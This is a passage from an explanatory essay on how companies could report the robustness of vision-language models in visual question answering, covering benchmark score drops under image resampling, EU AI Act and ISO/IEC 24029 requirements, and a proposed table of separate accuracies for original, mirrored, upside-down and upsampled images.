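A company could also argue that a robustness row would add little to its table. The published average drop on MMBench across all 133 VLM-RobustBench settings was 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. On unaltered tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.84 out of 1 on the string quartets, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and 0.19, so someone choosing between the two learns far more from those tests.

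Difficult clean images also contain some of the problems that alterations are meant to imitate. The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover less than 0.1% of the screen, and a page of string quartet music is crowded with small symbols. Because these images are unaltered, nobody has to check whether an alteration has changed the answer. The photographs that Garg and colleagues took from VizWiz even have real blur and bad framing.

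This argument is convincing about averages but weaker about the few settings that lower scores by 30 points. Saxena and colleagues point out that resampling can happen inside a processing pipeline, where the user cannot control it. An insurer whose app enlarges every photograph needs the score for enlarged photographs, and a score on sheet music is not a substitute.

A harder clean test also does not show whether a model would give the same answer for a second photograph of the same damaged car. This consistency hardly matters for many uses, but it matters a great deal when two customers with the same damage expect the same decision.

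### Law and formal standards

A legal duty could make companies publish such figures even when competition does not. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires their instructions for use to state the level against which the provider tested them. Neither article specifies a VQA test, an alteration or a minimum score. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Two providers could therefore both state a level of robustness but have measured different things.

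ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, is more technical, but it covers neural networks in general rather than VQA. Its second part covers formal methods for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a defined range. In principle, such a proof could cover all changes in brightness up to 10%. It is hard to see how one could cover every rewording of a question, because nobody can define that range precisely. Current VLMs are also very large for this kind of proof.

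### Separate scores for clean, flipped and resampled images

Saxena and colleagues propose separate scores, which would give readers more information than a single combined figure. The table applies this proposal to their own results, averaged over nine models. The upsampling figures are approximate because they come from the published shares of visual gain.

| Accuracy | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
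| Original images | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Mirrored | 81.3% | 32.4% |
| Upside down | 77.9% | 31.8% |
| Upsampled, mid severity | about 73% | about 29% |
| Upsampled, high severity | about 58% | about 27% |
| No image | 41.5% | 24.1% |

The no-image baseline in the bottom row is not part of that proposal, but it serves a similar purpose to another measure the same paper recommends, which is for companies to publish results on questions that cannot be answered without the image. Reporting the accuracies themselves also avoids having to choose between corruption scores that rank the models differently.

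The flipped images are the weakest part of the proposal. Some questions have a different answer when the picture is mirrored, and few users send photographs upside down. Resampled images are a better choice because phones, websites and the models routinely resize pictures. The report would have to give the enlargement factor, the resampling method, and whether the program cropped the result. It should also include reductions, which are probably more common than a sixfold enlargement.

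These rows would be more useful if they included the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right in each condition, which requires no extra queries. A second run on the original images would also help by showing how many answers change by chance, and it takes one more pass.
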